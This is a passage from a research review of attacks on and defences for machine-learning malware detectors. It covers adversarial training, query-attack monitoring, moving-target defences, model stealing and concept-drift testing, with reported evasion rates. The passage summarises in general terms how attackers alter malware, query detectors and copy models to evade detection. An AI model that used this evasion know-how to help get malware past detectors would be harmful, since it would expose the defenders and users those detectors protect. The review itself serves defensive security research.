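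Much of the imbalance comes from the detectors. He and colleagues list 16 representative detectors, of which 11 use static analysis, four use dynamic analysis and one uses both. Researchers comparing a new defence with earlier ones will therefore usually choose a static detector.

Behavioural data are also harder to obtain and share. BODMAS offers ready-made static features for 134,435 files, while the newer of Nti's two memory datasets has 8,498 malicious samples and only 1,125 benign ones. Nti worked from precomputed tables and left out the raw memory dumps and the largest log file, partly because of their size. Records from real users' computers would be more realistic, but they can contain private information. A system built around one Android runtime or one line of processors also needs maintenance whenever these change.

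The tool Mantovani and colleagues used to identify packing methods took about 90 minutes per file, so their 14,583 packed programs would need about two and a half years on a single machine. Adding an attacker adds to the machine time, because the attacker changes each file repeatedly and a dynamic detector has to run every new version. An evasion test with 100 programs, ten attempts each and a limit of 40 minutes per run could take up to 667 hours of machine time, and researchers would have to repeat it for a second defence.

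## Experiments on training models to resist attack

Because attackers can alter files, developers can add altered files to the training data. This method, adversarial training, comes from image recognition. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defences against twelve attacks. Most of the defences borrowed from image recognition did poorly on malware, but adversarial training did not.

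### The training loop

Adversarial training repeats four steps:

1. Attack the current model by altering malicious training files.
2. Add the altered files to the training data, labelled as malware.
3. Train the model on the altered and original files together.
4. Attack the updated model and start again.

The repetition matters because a model that has learned to recognise one set of altered files may still miss others. According to *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018), earlier malware studies had only retrained their models with altered files. The 2018 work made the attack part of training by treating the two as a single min-max problem. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, use a form that counts both altered and original files. Let the loss ℓ_θ(x) measure how wrong a model with parameters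 θ is about a training file x, and let P(x) be the set of altered versions that an attacker could make of x. The version that the model gets most wrong has a loss of

w_θ(x) = max ℓ_θ(z), taken over every z in P(x).

Training then looks for the parameters θ that minimise the sum, over all training files, of

(1 − λ) ℓ_θ(x) + λ w_θ(x).

The attacker searches for the version of a file that maximises the loss, and the developer searches for parameters that minimise the loss even on that version. λ, often 0.5, sets the balance between altered and original files.

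P(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the model should classify correctly. For images, it usually contains every picture that differs only slightly from x, but for programs it contains files that behave like x, however different their bytes are. Developers can't search all of these files, so they rely on an attack that finds a version the model handles badly, but perhaps not the one it handles worst. Training this way therefore doesn't prove that the model resists every file in P(x), and a better attack may still defeat it.

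### Random and guided changes to Windows programs

Developers of image models often rotate or crop training pictures at random so that the model learns to ignore such differences. Lucas and colleagues tested whether random changes would also help MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes. They replaced instructions with equivalent ones, moved blocks of code and appended bytes to the file, none of which alters the program's behaviour. In the guided version of these changes, the attacker uses the model's gradients to estimate how each change would affect the malware score, and keeps the changes that lower it.

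In the final test, attackers had perfect knowledge of the model and could make up to 200 rounds of changes to each of 100 malicious programs. An attack succeeded if the program's score fell below the threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate.

Training on random changes did little to protect the model. Attacks that moved code succeeded 90% of the time against the original model, 78% after training on random changes and 13% after training on guided ones. For attacks that appended bytes, the rates were 84%, 79% and 30%. Training with random instruction replacement left the success rate at 26%, while guided replacement cut it to 15% with less than half as much training. The model probably already detected most of the randomly altered files, so training on them changed it little.

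Training on guided changes helped even when the changes were less thorough than a real attack. Training on code altered by a single round of moves reduced the success of 200-round attacks from 90% to 30%, and ten rounds reduced it to 9%. Training on files that had grown by 1% also gave some protection against attacks that added 5%.

Stronger training examples could make a model worse. When Lucas and colleagues included files with up to 5% appended bytes in training, the model's detection rate on unaltered malware fell from 96% to 17% at a 0.1% false positive rate. Attacks that appended bytes also became more successful, because the malware's score no longer had to drop as much to fall below the detection threshold.

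### Protection against other attacks

Defenders seldom know which attack they will face, so the table shows how often each attack succeeded after training on each kind of change. The rows for moved code and replaced instructions give averages over several training settings, except the 76%, which is the best result. The last column gives the detection rate on unaltered malware at a 0.1% false positive rate.

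| Changes used in training | Moved code | Replaced instructions | Appended bytes | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96.1% |
| Moved code | 14% | 15% | 65% | 94.8% |
| Replaced instructions | 76% at best | 10% | Little change | 95.4% |
| Appended bytes | Moderate fall | 16% | 30% | 90.1% |
| All three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91.2% |

Training on attacks that move code also helped against attacks that replace instructions, perhaps because both rewrite code, but training on replaced instructions did little against appended bytes. Training on all three attacks protected well against each of them but lowered ordinary detection by about five percentage points.

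Lucas and colleagues then tested the model trained on all three on changes it had not seen, such as renamed and added file sections. It classified 49% of the altered malware correctly, compared with 23% for the original model. Some of these changes occasionally broke the program, so not every altered file would have been a usable attack.

The experiment covered only unpacked 32-bit programs that a disassembler could process and that the original model classified correctly with high confidence. It provides little evidence about packed malware or files near the decision boundary.

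### Training on sandbox reports

AutoRobust applies adversarial training to dynamic analysis. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) ran 26,200 Windows programs in a sandbox for 150 seconds each. They trained a model from a commercial antivirus product on the resulting reports, which list the files, registry keys, commands and system functions each program used.

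The attacker was a software agent trained by reinforcement learning. It tried sequences of changes to a malicious report and received a reward when the model classified the report as benign. The agent could add entries and replace most existing ones, such as file names, but could not remove anything or replace a system function, since that might break the program. If it renamed a file, it had to use the new name throughout the report. After each round of attacks, the model trained on the altered reports, and the cycle ran 15 times.

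For the final test, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch, because the old one might have missed weaknesses that a new one would find. They also tested a model trained on changes calculated from gradients, the usual method for images.

| Training method | Evasion with up to 1,000 changes | Evasion with up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
|---|---|---|---|
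| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| AutoRobust | 0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

An average report had about 1,000 entries, so the agent had plenty of room to change it. Ten changes were often enough to evade the original model. After training with AutoRobust, the model relied less on file names, which an attacker can easily replace, and more on commands and system functions.

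Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call a model robust with probability p if the best possible attacker succeeds with probability 1 − p. They prove that reinforcement learning can measure p if the agent finds the best attack strategy. In practice nobody knows whether the agent has found it, so an evasion rate of 0% shows only that this agent failed to evade the model.

The guarantee would also cover only the changes the agent was allowed to make. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues exclude attackers who rewrite a program's source code, although malware authors normally have that code. The malware they used came from three families that show malicious behaviour without an internet connection. These might be easier for a model to recognise than the mix of malware a company receives.

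### Whether training examples have to be working programs

The agent in AutoRobust edited reports rather than programs. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimated that building and running a new program for each change would have taken about seven years instead of 45 hours. They checked by hand, on a few programs, that a running program could produce the edited reports.

Many other defences also save time by working in feature space. PAD (2023), which He and colleagues consider the state of the art, uses a mixture of attacks to search for harmful changes to an app's feature list, so it depends less on the weaknesses of a single attack. The search has been proven to converge, but the proof only concerns feature lists. It doesn't establish that an attacker could build the corresponding apps, or that the search covers every app an attacker could build.

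He and colleagues warn that models trained in feature space may not resist attacks on real files. The gradient-based model in the AutoRobust experiment supports this warning, since its training barely reduced evasion. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that developers should train on every change an attacker could make and no others. They also cite a 2023 study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, which found that training on realistic attacks can be much more effective.

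Research on raw bytes complicates this advice. Lucas and colleagues had also tried a method called Greedy, which changes the most influential bytes in a file even if the file no longer runs. It gave some protection against all three of their attacks but reduced ordinary detection from 96% to 86%. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces an improved version, GreedyBlock. Its altered files don't have to run either, but they are more like both the originals and the products of real attacks. The paper reports that GreedyBlock produced models that were on average 54% more robust than those from earlier training methods, with 91% less computation.

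These results are compatible if a training example must resemble an attack but doesn't have to run. AutoRobust's edited reports and GreedyBlock's broken programs both imitate changes that an attacker might make, whereas unrestricted gradient-based changes may not. But the two studies used different detectors and attacks, so this explanation still needs a direct test. GreedyBlock also comes largely from the team behind the earlier method and was tested against the same three attacks.

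### Malicious Python packages

*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial training on files as they arrived in PyPI, a public repository of Python packages that programmers install and build into their own software. Attackers upload malicious packages hoping that someone will install them.

The researchers first used a benchmark of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 benign packages. They altered packages by disguising text and function calls, renaming parts of the code or adding useless code. They used an automated search to find the combination of changes that most reduced the model's malware score.

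| Detector | Detection of original packages | Detection of altered packages |
|---|---|---|
| GuardDog, a tool with fixed rules | 6.63% | 1.00% |
| Random forest | 90.54% | 12.10% |
| XGBoost, a set of boosted decision trees | 95.27% | 24.30% |
| XGBoost after adversarial training | 95.64% | 86.81% |

All figures are for a 1% false positive rate. Adversarial training restored most of the lost detection. The search prepared new packages against the retrained model, so the improvement was not due to memorised files. However, the search used the same kinds of disguise, and the detector's features include counts of patterns that these disguises leave behind, so the detector may do worse against a disguise its designers did not anticipate.

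The gain was much smaller on real uploads. Montaruli and colleagues collected 122,398 package releases over 80 days in late 2024. The ordinary model found 242 of the 354 known malicious releases. They tried ten versions of adversarial training, each using a different share of the altered packages. Only the version that used 20% did better than the ordinary model, and it found four more malicious releases. The version that used all the altered packages found 146.

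The best version detected six more obfuscated packages than the ordinary model (65 compared with 59), but two fewer packages without obfuscation. Montaruli and colleagues chose the 20% share because it did best on these uploads, so the net gain of four packages could easily be due to chance. They ran a fairer test on 91,949 releases from spring 2025, 216 of them malicious.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
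|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 147 found | 153 found |
| Benchmark and the 2024 uploads | 167 found | 180 found |

Adversarial training added six detections with the older training data and 13 with the newer data, without adding false alarms. Newer data helped more, adding 20 detections to the ordinary model. The two together added 33. Malicious packages often arrive in campaigns, groups of uploads with nearly identical code, so the 13 additional detections might represent only a few independent successes.

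This experiment partly fills a gap identified in the review by He and colleagues, who found no defence that had been evaluated in the real world. However, it concerns Python source code, and most of the malware had not been designed to evade this detector. The live results are therefore better evidence of what adversarial training adds in ordinary use than of how well it resists a determined attacker.

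### Limiting the influence of individual features

Some developers change the model instead of generating altered files. Sec-SVM, the version of Drebin by Demontis and colleagues that spreads its weights more evenly, minimises the same expression as the ordinary model but caps the size of each weight. In its simplest form, the condition is

|wⱼ| ≤ c for every feature j.

Suppose a malicious app scores 3 points above the boundary. If the largest weight is 1.5, changing two features with that weight brings it down to the boundary. If weights are capped at 0.3, the attacker has to change at least ten features. In general, with weights capped at c, lowering a score by m takes at least m/c changes.

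The cap makes each change less useful to an attacker but doesn't limit the number of changes, which helps explain why Pierazzi and colleagues could still evade Sec-SVM every time. A low cap also prevents the model from relying heavily on a feature that is a strong sign of malware.

Wang and colleagues proposed random feature removal in 2017, which makes the model less predictable. A layer at the front of a neural network sets some features to zero at random, both in training and in use. If it removes 30% of them, each benign feature that an attacker adds has a 30% chance of being ignored. The layer can also remove signs of malware, and two scans of the same file may give different verdicts.

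An ensemble combines several models, so an attacker has to fool enough of them to change the overall verdict. This helps only if the models have different weaknesses. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) gives each neural network a random selection of features and trains it adversarially. MTDroid (2024) trains different kinds of model on different parts of the data and replaces models during use, which makes it a moving-target defence.

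Lucas and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models that each specialise in one attack, because their specialised models did better than the model trained on all three. The best model trained only on moved code missed 9% of attacks that moved code, compared with 14% for the combined model. An ensemble that raised an alarm whenever any member did would keep this advantage, but it would also raise every member's false alarms.

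FD-VAE (2021) pairs a classifier with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an app's features and then tries to reconstruct them. Malware padded with benign features may have an unusual combination of features that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. The system labels an app benign only if both parts agree that it is. According to He and colleagues, the system worked against attackers with and without knowledge of the model, but it needs extensive tuning to stay accurate on ordinary apps and takes several times as long to train.

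### Accuracy and computing costs

Robust training often reduces accuracy on ordinary files and requires more computation, but researchers measure these effects in different ways. Lucas and colleagues report detection at a 0.1% false positive rate, Montaruli and colleagues mostly use 1%, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues give overall accuracy.

AutoRobust could have a serious false alarm problem despite its accuracy of 99.1%. About a third of the programs in its dataset were benign. If the test set had the same mix, the false positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if every error was missed malware, to about 2.7%, if every error was a false alarm. A company deciding whether to use the model would need to know the actual rate.

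Computing time varies just as widely. Lucas and colleagues calculated that training on replaced instructions with the full 200 rounds would take about 31 years. They made it feasible by limiting the rounds, speeding up the software and using more than 140 parallel workers on 13 servers. Even so, Lucas and colleagues (2024) estimate that the model trained on all three changes needed about 174 days of processor time.

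Testing also takes a lot of computation, averaging about 17 days of processor time per model in the 2024 study. The study introduces measurements that need less computation and predict how well a model will resist the full attacks. Their predictions correlated closely with the true results (r ≥ 0.90), and developers could use them to find the most robust model in a group with 20% to 50% of the usual computation. This makes it easier to retrain a detector on new malware without losing its resistance to attack.

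### Attacks on the training process

All these methods rely on the training software and hardware doing what the developer intended. Attacks on the training process exist for image models, but He and colleagues found none specialised for malware detectors. They mention tampering by library contributors and hardware suppliers, as well as rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly accesses one part of memory to change bits stored nearby. Changing the right bits could alter a model's parameters without touching its training data.

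The study of Python packages gives some idea of the risk from software. Its final detector, set to a false positive rate of 0.1%, found 92 malicious releases on PyPI in 37 days. Most belonged to campaigns that stole passwords and other data, and the study describes none that tampered with a model in training. Over the same period, the researchers examined 1,596 releases of packages used by a large software company and knew of no attack on any of them. Attackers clearly use malicious packages, but reaching a particular company's training system with one is harder than uploading it.

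Adversarial training offers no protection against an attacker who can tamper with the program that runs it. If the attacker plants a backdoor, accuracy tests might not reveal it.

### Privacy of training data and models

Companies may want to train detectors on files and activity records from their customers' computers, which can contain private information. A finished model might reveal some of it. Differential privacy, which He and colleagues found missing from malware detection, would limit this risk. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one file, and let M be a training procedure that includes random noise. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

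P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

When ε and δ are small, someone who examines the model can learn very little about whether a particular file was in the training data. He and colleagues mention the method in connection with model confidentiality, but it protects the training data and does not stop anyone from copying the model.

This method may be difficult to use for malware detection. If no single file can have much influence, the model may struggle to learn about a new malware family from a few examples. The same limit could make poisoning harder, especially attacks such as SBV that need only a few files. An experiment would have to measure both effects, along with the loss of ordinary accuracy.

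FEDRoid, an Android detector from 2023, uses federated learning to address part of the problem. Each participant trains on its own files and shares model updates instead of the files. The updates can still reveal information about the files unless the developers add further protection. Participants can also poison the model in a new way, by sending false updates.

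## Experiments on evading, probing and copying a deployed model

Training can only prepare a model for attacks that its developers anticipated. After deployment, attackers can often send the model files, read its verdicts and adjust their next attempt. Of the 20 stage 4 attacks in the review by He and colleagues, 19 are attempts to evade the model and one copies it.

### Evasion by attacker knowledge

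By a hand count of their table, four of the 19 evasion attacks assume perfect knowledge of the detector, eight assume limited knowledge and seven assume none. Zero-knowledge attacks date back to at least 2016, the year of the earliest one in the table.

An attacker with perfect knowledge can calculate which changes lower the malware score most and needs no queries. Pierazzi and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge in their attack on Drebin, which succeeded every time. They support this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

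The term "limited knowledge" covers attackers with very different resources. Many use transfer attacks, which rely on a substitute model. In *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* (2025), the attacker can build the substitute from public data and the target's responses. The attacker also has the malware's source code and can therefore rewrite the program itself. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ruled out such rewriting when they trained AutoRobust.

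Attackers with zero knowledge often rely on queries. They change a file, submit it and use the verdict to guide the next change, until the model classifies the file as benign. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) compared two levels of attacker knowledge on the same files and the same six models that already had some defence. An attacker who saw only the verdicts and knew roughly what kind of features the models used evaded them over 70% of the time on average. For an attacker who also had the training data, the average peaked at 84% to 94%, depending on the dataset. Keeping the training data secret therefore offered little protection against an attacker who could keep submitting queries. In most cases, 100 queries or fewer were enough.

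### Why success rates cannot be ranked

He and colleagues report that AdvDroidZero, a 2023 zero-knowledge attack on Android detectors, evaded commercial antivirus engines about 90% of the time. In their own poisoning experiment, it evaded the unpoisoned research models only about 30% of the time. That experiment used different files and allowed only ten queries per file, so the research models were not necessarily three times as robust as the commercial engines.

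The differences between studies are even larger.

| Study | Attacker's knowledge | Target | Effort allowed | What the attacker altered | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues | Perfect | Drebin, ordinary and hardened | No queries needed | Android apps | 100% |
| Lucas and colleagues | Perfect | MalConv without extra training | 200 rounds of changes | Windows programs | 26–90% |
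| Rashid and Such | Training data and features | Six defended models | Usually 100 queries or fewer | Lists of features | 84–94% at peak |
| He and colleagues | None | Neural networks | 10 queries | Android apps | About 30% |

Studies define "success" differently. For Lucas and colleagues, it depended on where they set the detection threshold. Pierazzi and colleagues left out apps that crashed their analysis software.

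Rashid and Such did not build the altered programs. They reversed any change to the feature list that would obviously break the malware, and cited an earlier study in which just over 60% of files altered under similar rules ran as expected. If the same share worked here, and broken files were as likely to evade detection as working ones, a 90% evasion rate would mean that about 54% of the altered files both evaded detection and worked. Comparing results within one study is safer because most of these choices stay the same.

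### Monitoring the sequence of queries

During a query attack, the detector receives many versions of one malicious file. MalProtect looks for signs of this before it lets the detector answer:

1. Add the new file's features to a history of the last 10,000 queries from all users.
2. Calculate six scores for how suspicious the file looks.
3. Combine the scores with a small model trained on simulated queries, some from attacks and some not.
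4. If this model finds an attack, return the verdict "malware".
5. Otherwise, pass the file to the detector and return its verdict.

One score measures how closely the new file resembles an earlier query. Let d be the smallest number of features by which it differs from any file in the history, and D the average difference between files in the training data. The score is

(D − d) / D.

If training files differ by 50 features on average and the new file differs from an earlier query by only 5, the score is 0.9. An attacker could add unrelated features to make each version look different, so another score counts the features that the new file shares with an earlier one. The malware cannot work without some of its features, so these reappear in every version.

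Two more scores measure whether the file has unusually many features, which can happen when an attacker pads malware with benign content. The last two, like FD-VAE, use an autoencoder and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of an unusual combination of features. In each pair, one score compares the file with the training data and the other with recent queries.

Rashid and Such tested MalProtect on Android apps from AndroZoo and the older Drebin collection, and on Windows programs from a dataset called SLEIPNIR. Each dataset had equal numbers of malicious and benign files, and the researchers used about 230 malicious files from each in their attacks. The table shows the results for the attacker who had the training data.

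| Dataset | Average evasion without MalProtect | With MalProtect | Relative reduction | Queries before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | 84% | 13% | 85% | About 6 |
| SLEIPNIR | 94% | 5% | 95% | About 6 |
| Drebin | 91% | 6% | 93% | About 2 |

Three monitoring methods adapted from other fields did worse. The best result among them was PRADA's average evasion rate of 19% on the Windows data, but PRADA also raised many false alarms.

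Rashid and Such also simulated an attacker who knew exactly how MalProtect worked and tried to make each query look normal. This attacker gained no significant advantage. However, the test covered only the Android datasets and one protected model. The attack also sometimes failed because it discarded benign features it needed, so a better-designed attack might be more effective.

Opening many accounts doesn't help an attacker, because the history ignores who sent each file. Spreading the queries over time might help. A service that receives a million files a day would replace a history of 10,000 about every 14 minutes, so a patient attacker's earlier versions could be gone before the next one arrived. Rashid and Such leave this case to future work and argue that the attacker would have to know the size of the history and accept the delay.

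A longer history would also slow the detector. With 10,000 queries, the longest wait for a verdict was about 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, and it grew in proportion to the history. At that rate, a million queries would mean a wait of 40 to 60 seconds, although a powerful graphics processor roughly halved the time on some datasets. Storage should not be a problem, but the reported 0.08 MB for 10,000 queries looks too low. It allows eight bytes per file, which can't hold the features of a typical app. Storing Drebin's full lists of 58,975 ones and zeros for 10,000 files would take about 74 MB.

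The model produced about as many false alarms with MalProtect as without it. However, the test files were all different, whereas real users often submit the same popular installer or successive versions of one program. Such submissions would score highly for similarity without any attack, and the experiment doesn't show how often MalProtect would block them.

### Judging a single file

An attacker who prepares a file against a substitute model may need to submit it only once. The query history then contains no earlier version of the file, but MalProtect can still respond because its most influential score doesn't use the history. That score compares the autoencoder's error on the new file with the largest error in the training data. MalProtect is therefore, at least in its design, another exception to the claim by He and colleagues that no defence can assess a single query.

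Rashid and Such tested MalProtect on a mix of files of this kind and ordinary ones, and its accuracy stayed above 90%. The test was fairly easy because the attacks came from other fields, and undoing their forbidden changes could weaken the altered files. The protected neural network had also trained on files from similar attacks.

In tests by He and colleagues, the drift detector flagged many evasive files, but the attacker did not take the detector into account. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), the attacker targets both the drift detector and the malware classifier. The study reports no earlier attack on a drift detector for malware, so previous successes against evasion are weak evidence of how well these detectors work against an attacker who expects one.

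### Cleaning the features before classification

Zhou and colleagues (2023) used a denoising autoencoder to remove an attacker's changes instead of rejecting the file. Such a network learns to recover original feature lists from copies with added errors. It reconstructs the features of each incoming file, and the detector classifies the reconstructed list.

An attacker might add a popular maps library to malware that sends text messages. If the library rarely occurs with the malware's other features, the autoencoder may remove it from the feature list, so that the detector can recognise the malware again. But the autoencoder might also remove an unusual feature from a benign app. An attacker who knew about the autoencoder could look for additions that it leaves in place.

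The method needs no query history, so it works the same way whether the attacker sends one query or spreads thousands over many accounts. He and colleagues warn that both purification and query monitoring may be easy to evade for an attacker who knows how they work. Their summary of the method gives no evasion rate, attacker model or processing time, so it can't be compared with MalProtect.

### Changing the model that answers

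A moving-target defence varies the detector so that an attacker can't study one fixed model. Rashid and Such (2022), in *StratDef*, built a system that chooses a model for each file:

1. Train decision trees, random forests, neural networks and linear models, with and without defences such as adversarial training.
2. Score each model under different levels of attack, by adding its accuracy, F1 score and AUC and subtracting its false positive and false negative rates.
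3. Keep either the five best models or the best model of each type.
4. Give each remaining model a probability of answering.
5. When a file arrives, choose one model at random with these probabilities.

In one version, a model's probability of answering a query depends on its rank. With three models, the best answers half of the queries, the second best a third and the weakest a sixth. A file that evades the two weaker models but not the best one then has a 50% chance of passing. Another version calculates the probabilities from a game between the defender and the attacker. This sometimes led to the same model being used for every file, which removed the randomness.

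Rashid and Such tested their defence, StratDef, on Drebin apps from 2010 to 2012 and the SLEIPNIR Windows programs. Their strongest attacker had the training data and knew the features, but didn't know the models inside StratDef. When every test file was altered malware, the best version of StratDef detected 52.6% of the Android files and all of the Windows ones. On the Android files, an ordinary neural network detected 7% and a linear model 2%.

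Several adversarially trained models also detected over 50% of the Android files and over 90% of the Windows files when used alone. Much of StratDef's advantage may therefore come from the models it contains rather than from switching between them. Rashid and Such seem to have used the same altered files to plan StratDef's choices and to test it, which could overstate its performance.

In another test, the attacker trained a substitute model on StratDef's predictions. At worst, 19% of the altered Android files and under 1% of the Windows ones evaded detection. Each file had to be submitted only once, so this test covers the case in which MalProtect has no query history. Neither test included an attacker who knew how StratDef chose its models. Spreading queries across accounts would make no difference, because StratDef doesn't track queries.

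StratDef did poorly when an attacker could keep querying it. The later MalProtect study included it among six defended models, and only veto voting gave some protection against the query attacks. Veto voting flags a file if any member of a group of models does, and it had wrongly flagged up to 25% of benign apps in an earlier test on Drebin data. Rashid and Such had already acknowledged that StratDef couldn't detect an attack in progress, and suggested combining it with query monitoring.

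StratDef adds little overhead once the models exist, because only one model examines each file and a verdict takes about as long as it would from a single model. A voting group needs a result from every member and has to keep them all in memory, and one member of such a group needed more than 0.7 GB.

MTDroid goes further by replacing models during use. According to He and colleagues, it selects models in two stages and updates the pool according to the number of queries and failures. These updates could make what an attacker learned from earlier queries out of date. But a failure can trigger an update only if somebody notices it, and successful evasion usually goes unnoticed at first. In their summary, He and colleagues credit MTDroid with state-of-the-art accuracy and robustness but give no figures for either, or for the resources it uses. They also don't mention any tests against an attacker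 who knew about the updates, used many accounts or needed only one query.

### Copying a model through its answers

Model stealing can reveal a model's behaviour, design or parameters, and He and colleagues add that stealing a malware detector can also reveal its feature extractor. *HODA* (2021), which proposes a way to detect model stealing in general, distinguishes two motives. A thief who wants to use the copy as a product needs it to be accurate, while an attacker preparing for evasion needs it to agree with the target, even where the target is wrong.

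Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, studied the second motive. They copied three publicly available models and four antivirus products for home users. The attacker received only a verdict of malicious or benign for each file, and used active learning to choose the most informative files to submit. The attacker knew the features and training data of the public models, but not those of the antivirus products.

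The best copies agreed with the public models on up to 99% of files, after training on less than 4% as much data. Copying the products with at least 97% agreement took 4,000 queries or fewer. An earlier attack, described in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), produced a copy that agreed with its target on nearly 90% of inputs.

Agreement is high partly because both models are usually right. Two detectors that are each correct on 97% of files must agree on at least 94%, even if neither copied the other. Agreement on the files that the target gets wrong would be a better measure of how much the attacker has learned.

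Rigaki and Garcia then tested whether the copies helped with evasion. Malware prepared against one type of copy evaded two of the public models 35% to 70% of the time, but the copies were much less useful against two of the four antivirus products. Attacking the target directly worked better, but against an antivirus product it took a long time and was easy to detect if the product was online.

He and colleagues consider model stealing to need too many queries and to rely on strong assumptions. The criticism of its assumptions fits the public models better than the products. Whether 4,000 queries are too many depends on how the attacker gets the verdicts. A server can limit or record queries, but the vendor may never see scans by a product running offline. Once the copy is finished, the attacker can also prepare malware without querying the target again, so query monitoring has to detect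 the copying itself. MalProtect might have difficulty detecting it, because an attacker can build a copy from ordinary files that don't resemble one another.

As He and colleagues found no specialised defence, developers would have to borrow one from another field. The existing ones fit the problem badly:

- Some hide or distort the model's confidence scores, but antivirus products generally return only a verdict, and Rigaki and Garcia copied them anyway. Changing the verdicts would mislead customers.
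- Watermarking teaches a model unusual answers that identify a copy. The owner has to query the suspected copy to check, which is impossible if a malware author keeps it private. Some methods also require changes to the input that are harder to make in a program than in an image.

PRADA was originally a defence against model stealing. Rashid and Such applied it to malware detectors to stop evasion, so their results don't show how well it would detect copying. StratDef makes a useful copy harder to build but doesn't keep the model secret.

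### Adding benign content and removing malicious traits

Adding content to malware is easier than removing content, because the original code can stay unchanged. He et al. observe that current query attacks mostly insert benign content and leave the malicious features intact. They point out that such attacks can hardly get past a monotone classifier, and suggest that researchers study attacks that remove malicious features without breaking the malware.

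The four-stage division makes this shortage look larger than it is, because it places obfuscation, which also hides malicious features, in stage 2. Researchers have studied obfuscation extensively, and a 2022 method used reinforcement learning to choose a sequence of obfuscations. They have done less work on attackers who use a particular detector's outputs to decide which features to hide.

Some of MalProtect's scores are tuned to detect added features. The two scores based on the number of features rise when a file is padded and fall when features are removed. Removal can also reduce the number of features that two versions share. The autoencoder might still detect that a file lacks features that normally occur together, but Rashid and Such did not measure this separately. The attacker who knew about MalProtect removed features mainly to make queries look normal. In some tests this discarded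 the benign features that helped the file evade detection, so the results don't show what would happen if an attacker removed the malicious ones.

The StratDef results suggest that letting an attacker remove features could matter. The attacker could add and remove features in the Android data but only add them in the Windows data, and evasion was much more successful on Android. Rashid and Such attribute the difference to the wider choice of changes. The attacker could add or remove network addresses and app components, which made up 96% of the changes to the Android files, but the published breakdown doesn't separate additions from removals. The Android and Windows experiments also differ in their files, features and models. A fairer test would attack the same Android detector twice, once with removals allowed and once without.

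## Tests on newer malware than the model was trained on

Because of concept drift, a deployed detector can lose accuracy even if nobody tries to evade it. Many researchers use ten-fold cross-validation, which can easily hide this loss. They shuffle their files, divide them into ten parts, and test each part with a model trained on the other nine. If the files span several years, the model may train on malware from 2016 and be tested on malware from 2014. It has usually also trained on a close relative of each test file, because shuffling puts variants of the same family in both the training and test sets.

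### TESSERACT's rules for a realistic test

The original version of *TESSERACT* (2019) sets three rules to prevent such errors:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. Within each test period, the malicious and benign files must have the same range of dates. Otherwise the model may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by the system functions they call.
3. The share of malware in the test data must be close to its share in real use, which the researchers put at about 10% for Android. The share in the training data may differ.

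They used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016 to measure what happens when an experiment breaks these rules. They tested Drebin and a second detector, MaMaDroid, which records the order of calls between Android functions.

| Type of test | Malware in test data | Drebin's F1 | MaMaDroid's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on newer apps, testing on older ones | 10% | 0.76 | 0.49 |
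| Malware and benign apps from different periods | 10% | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three rules kept | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Correct time order, but mostly malware | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

A program that flagged every file would score 0.95 when 90% of the files are malicious, so the high score in the bottom row doesn't show that the detector works. An unrealistic mix of files can therefore hide drift completely, even in a test that keeps the files in time order.

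To compare detectors over time, *TESSERACT* calculates a score for each month and then takes the area under the resulting curve. If f₁ to f_N are the monthly scores, the area under time is

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁)/2,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. A detector with a perfect score every month has an AUT of 1.

In the extended study, Kan and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years without retraining. Its AUT for F1 was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. Cross-validation on the same collection had given an F1 of 0.85. A neural network using the same features had looked more durable than Drebin in the original two-year test, but over four years their AUTs were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.50.

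He and colleagues treat drift as a threat to availability because it raises false alarms. Missed malware was the larger problem for Drebin, which missed 13,251 malicious apps over the four years and wrongly flagged 3,201 benign ones. Its recall fell much sooner than its precision, which held up for about two years. Kan and colleagues also changed the share of malware in the training data, which raised the neural network's AUT for F1 from 0.49 to 0.53. A version tuned for recall averaged 0.91 but raised 86,487 false alarms.

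### How old the test data are

The table lists the data used in some of the main attacks and defences. The last column shows the number of years from the newest files to the latest study named in the row.

| Data | Dates of the files | Studies | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin's app collection | 2010–2012 | Rashid and Such (2022, 2023) | 11 |
| AndroZoo apps with known families | January 2015 to October 2016 | Yang and colleagues (2022), He and colleagues (2025) | 9 |
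| EMBER | 2017 and earlier | Severi and colleagues (2020), Tian and colleagues (2023) | 6 |
| AndroZoo sample for *TESSERACT* | 2014–2018 | Kan and colleagues (2024) | 6 |
| Google Play apps | 2021–2024 | Herzog and colleagues (2026) | 2 |
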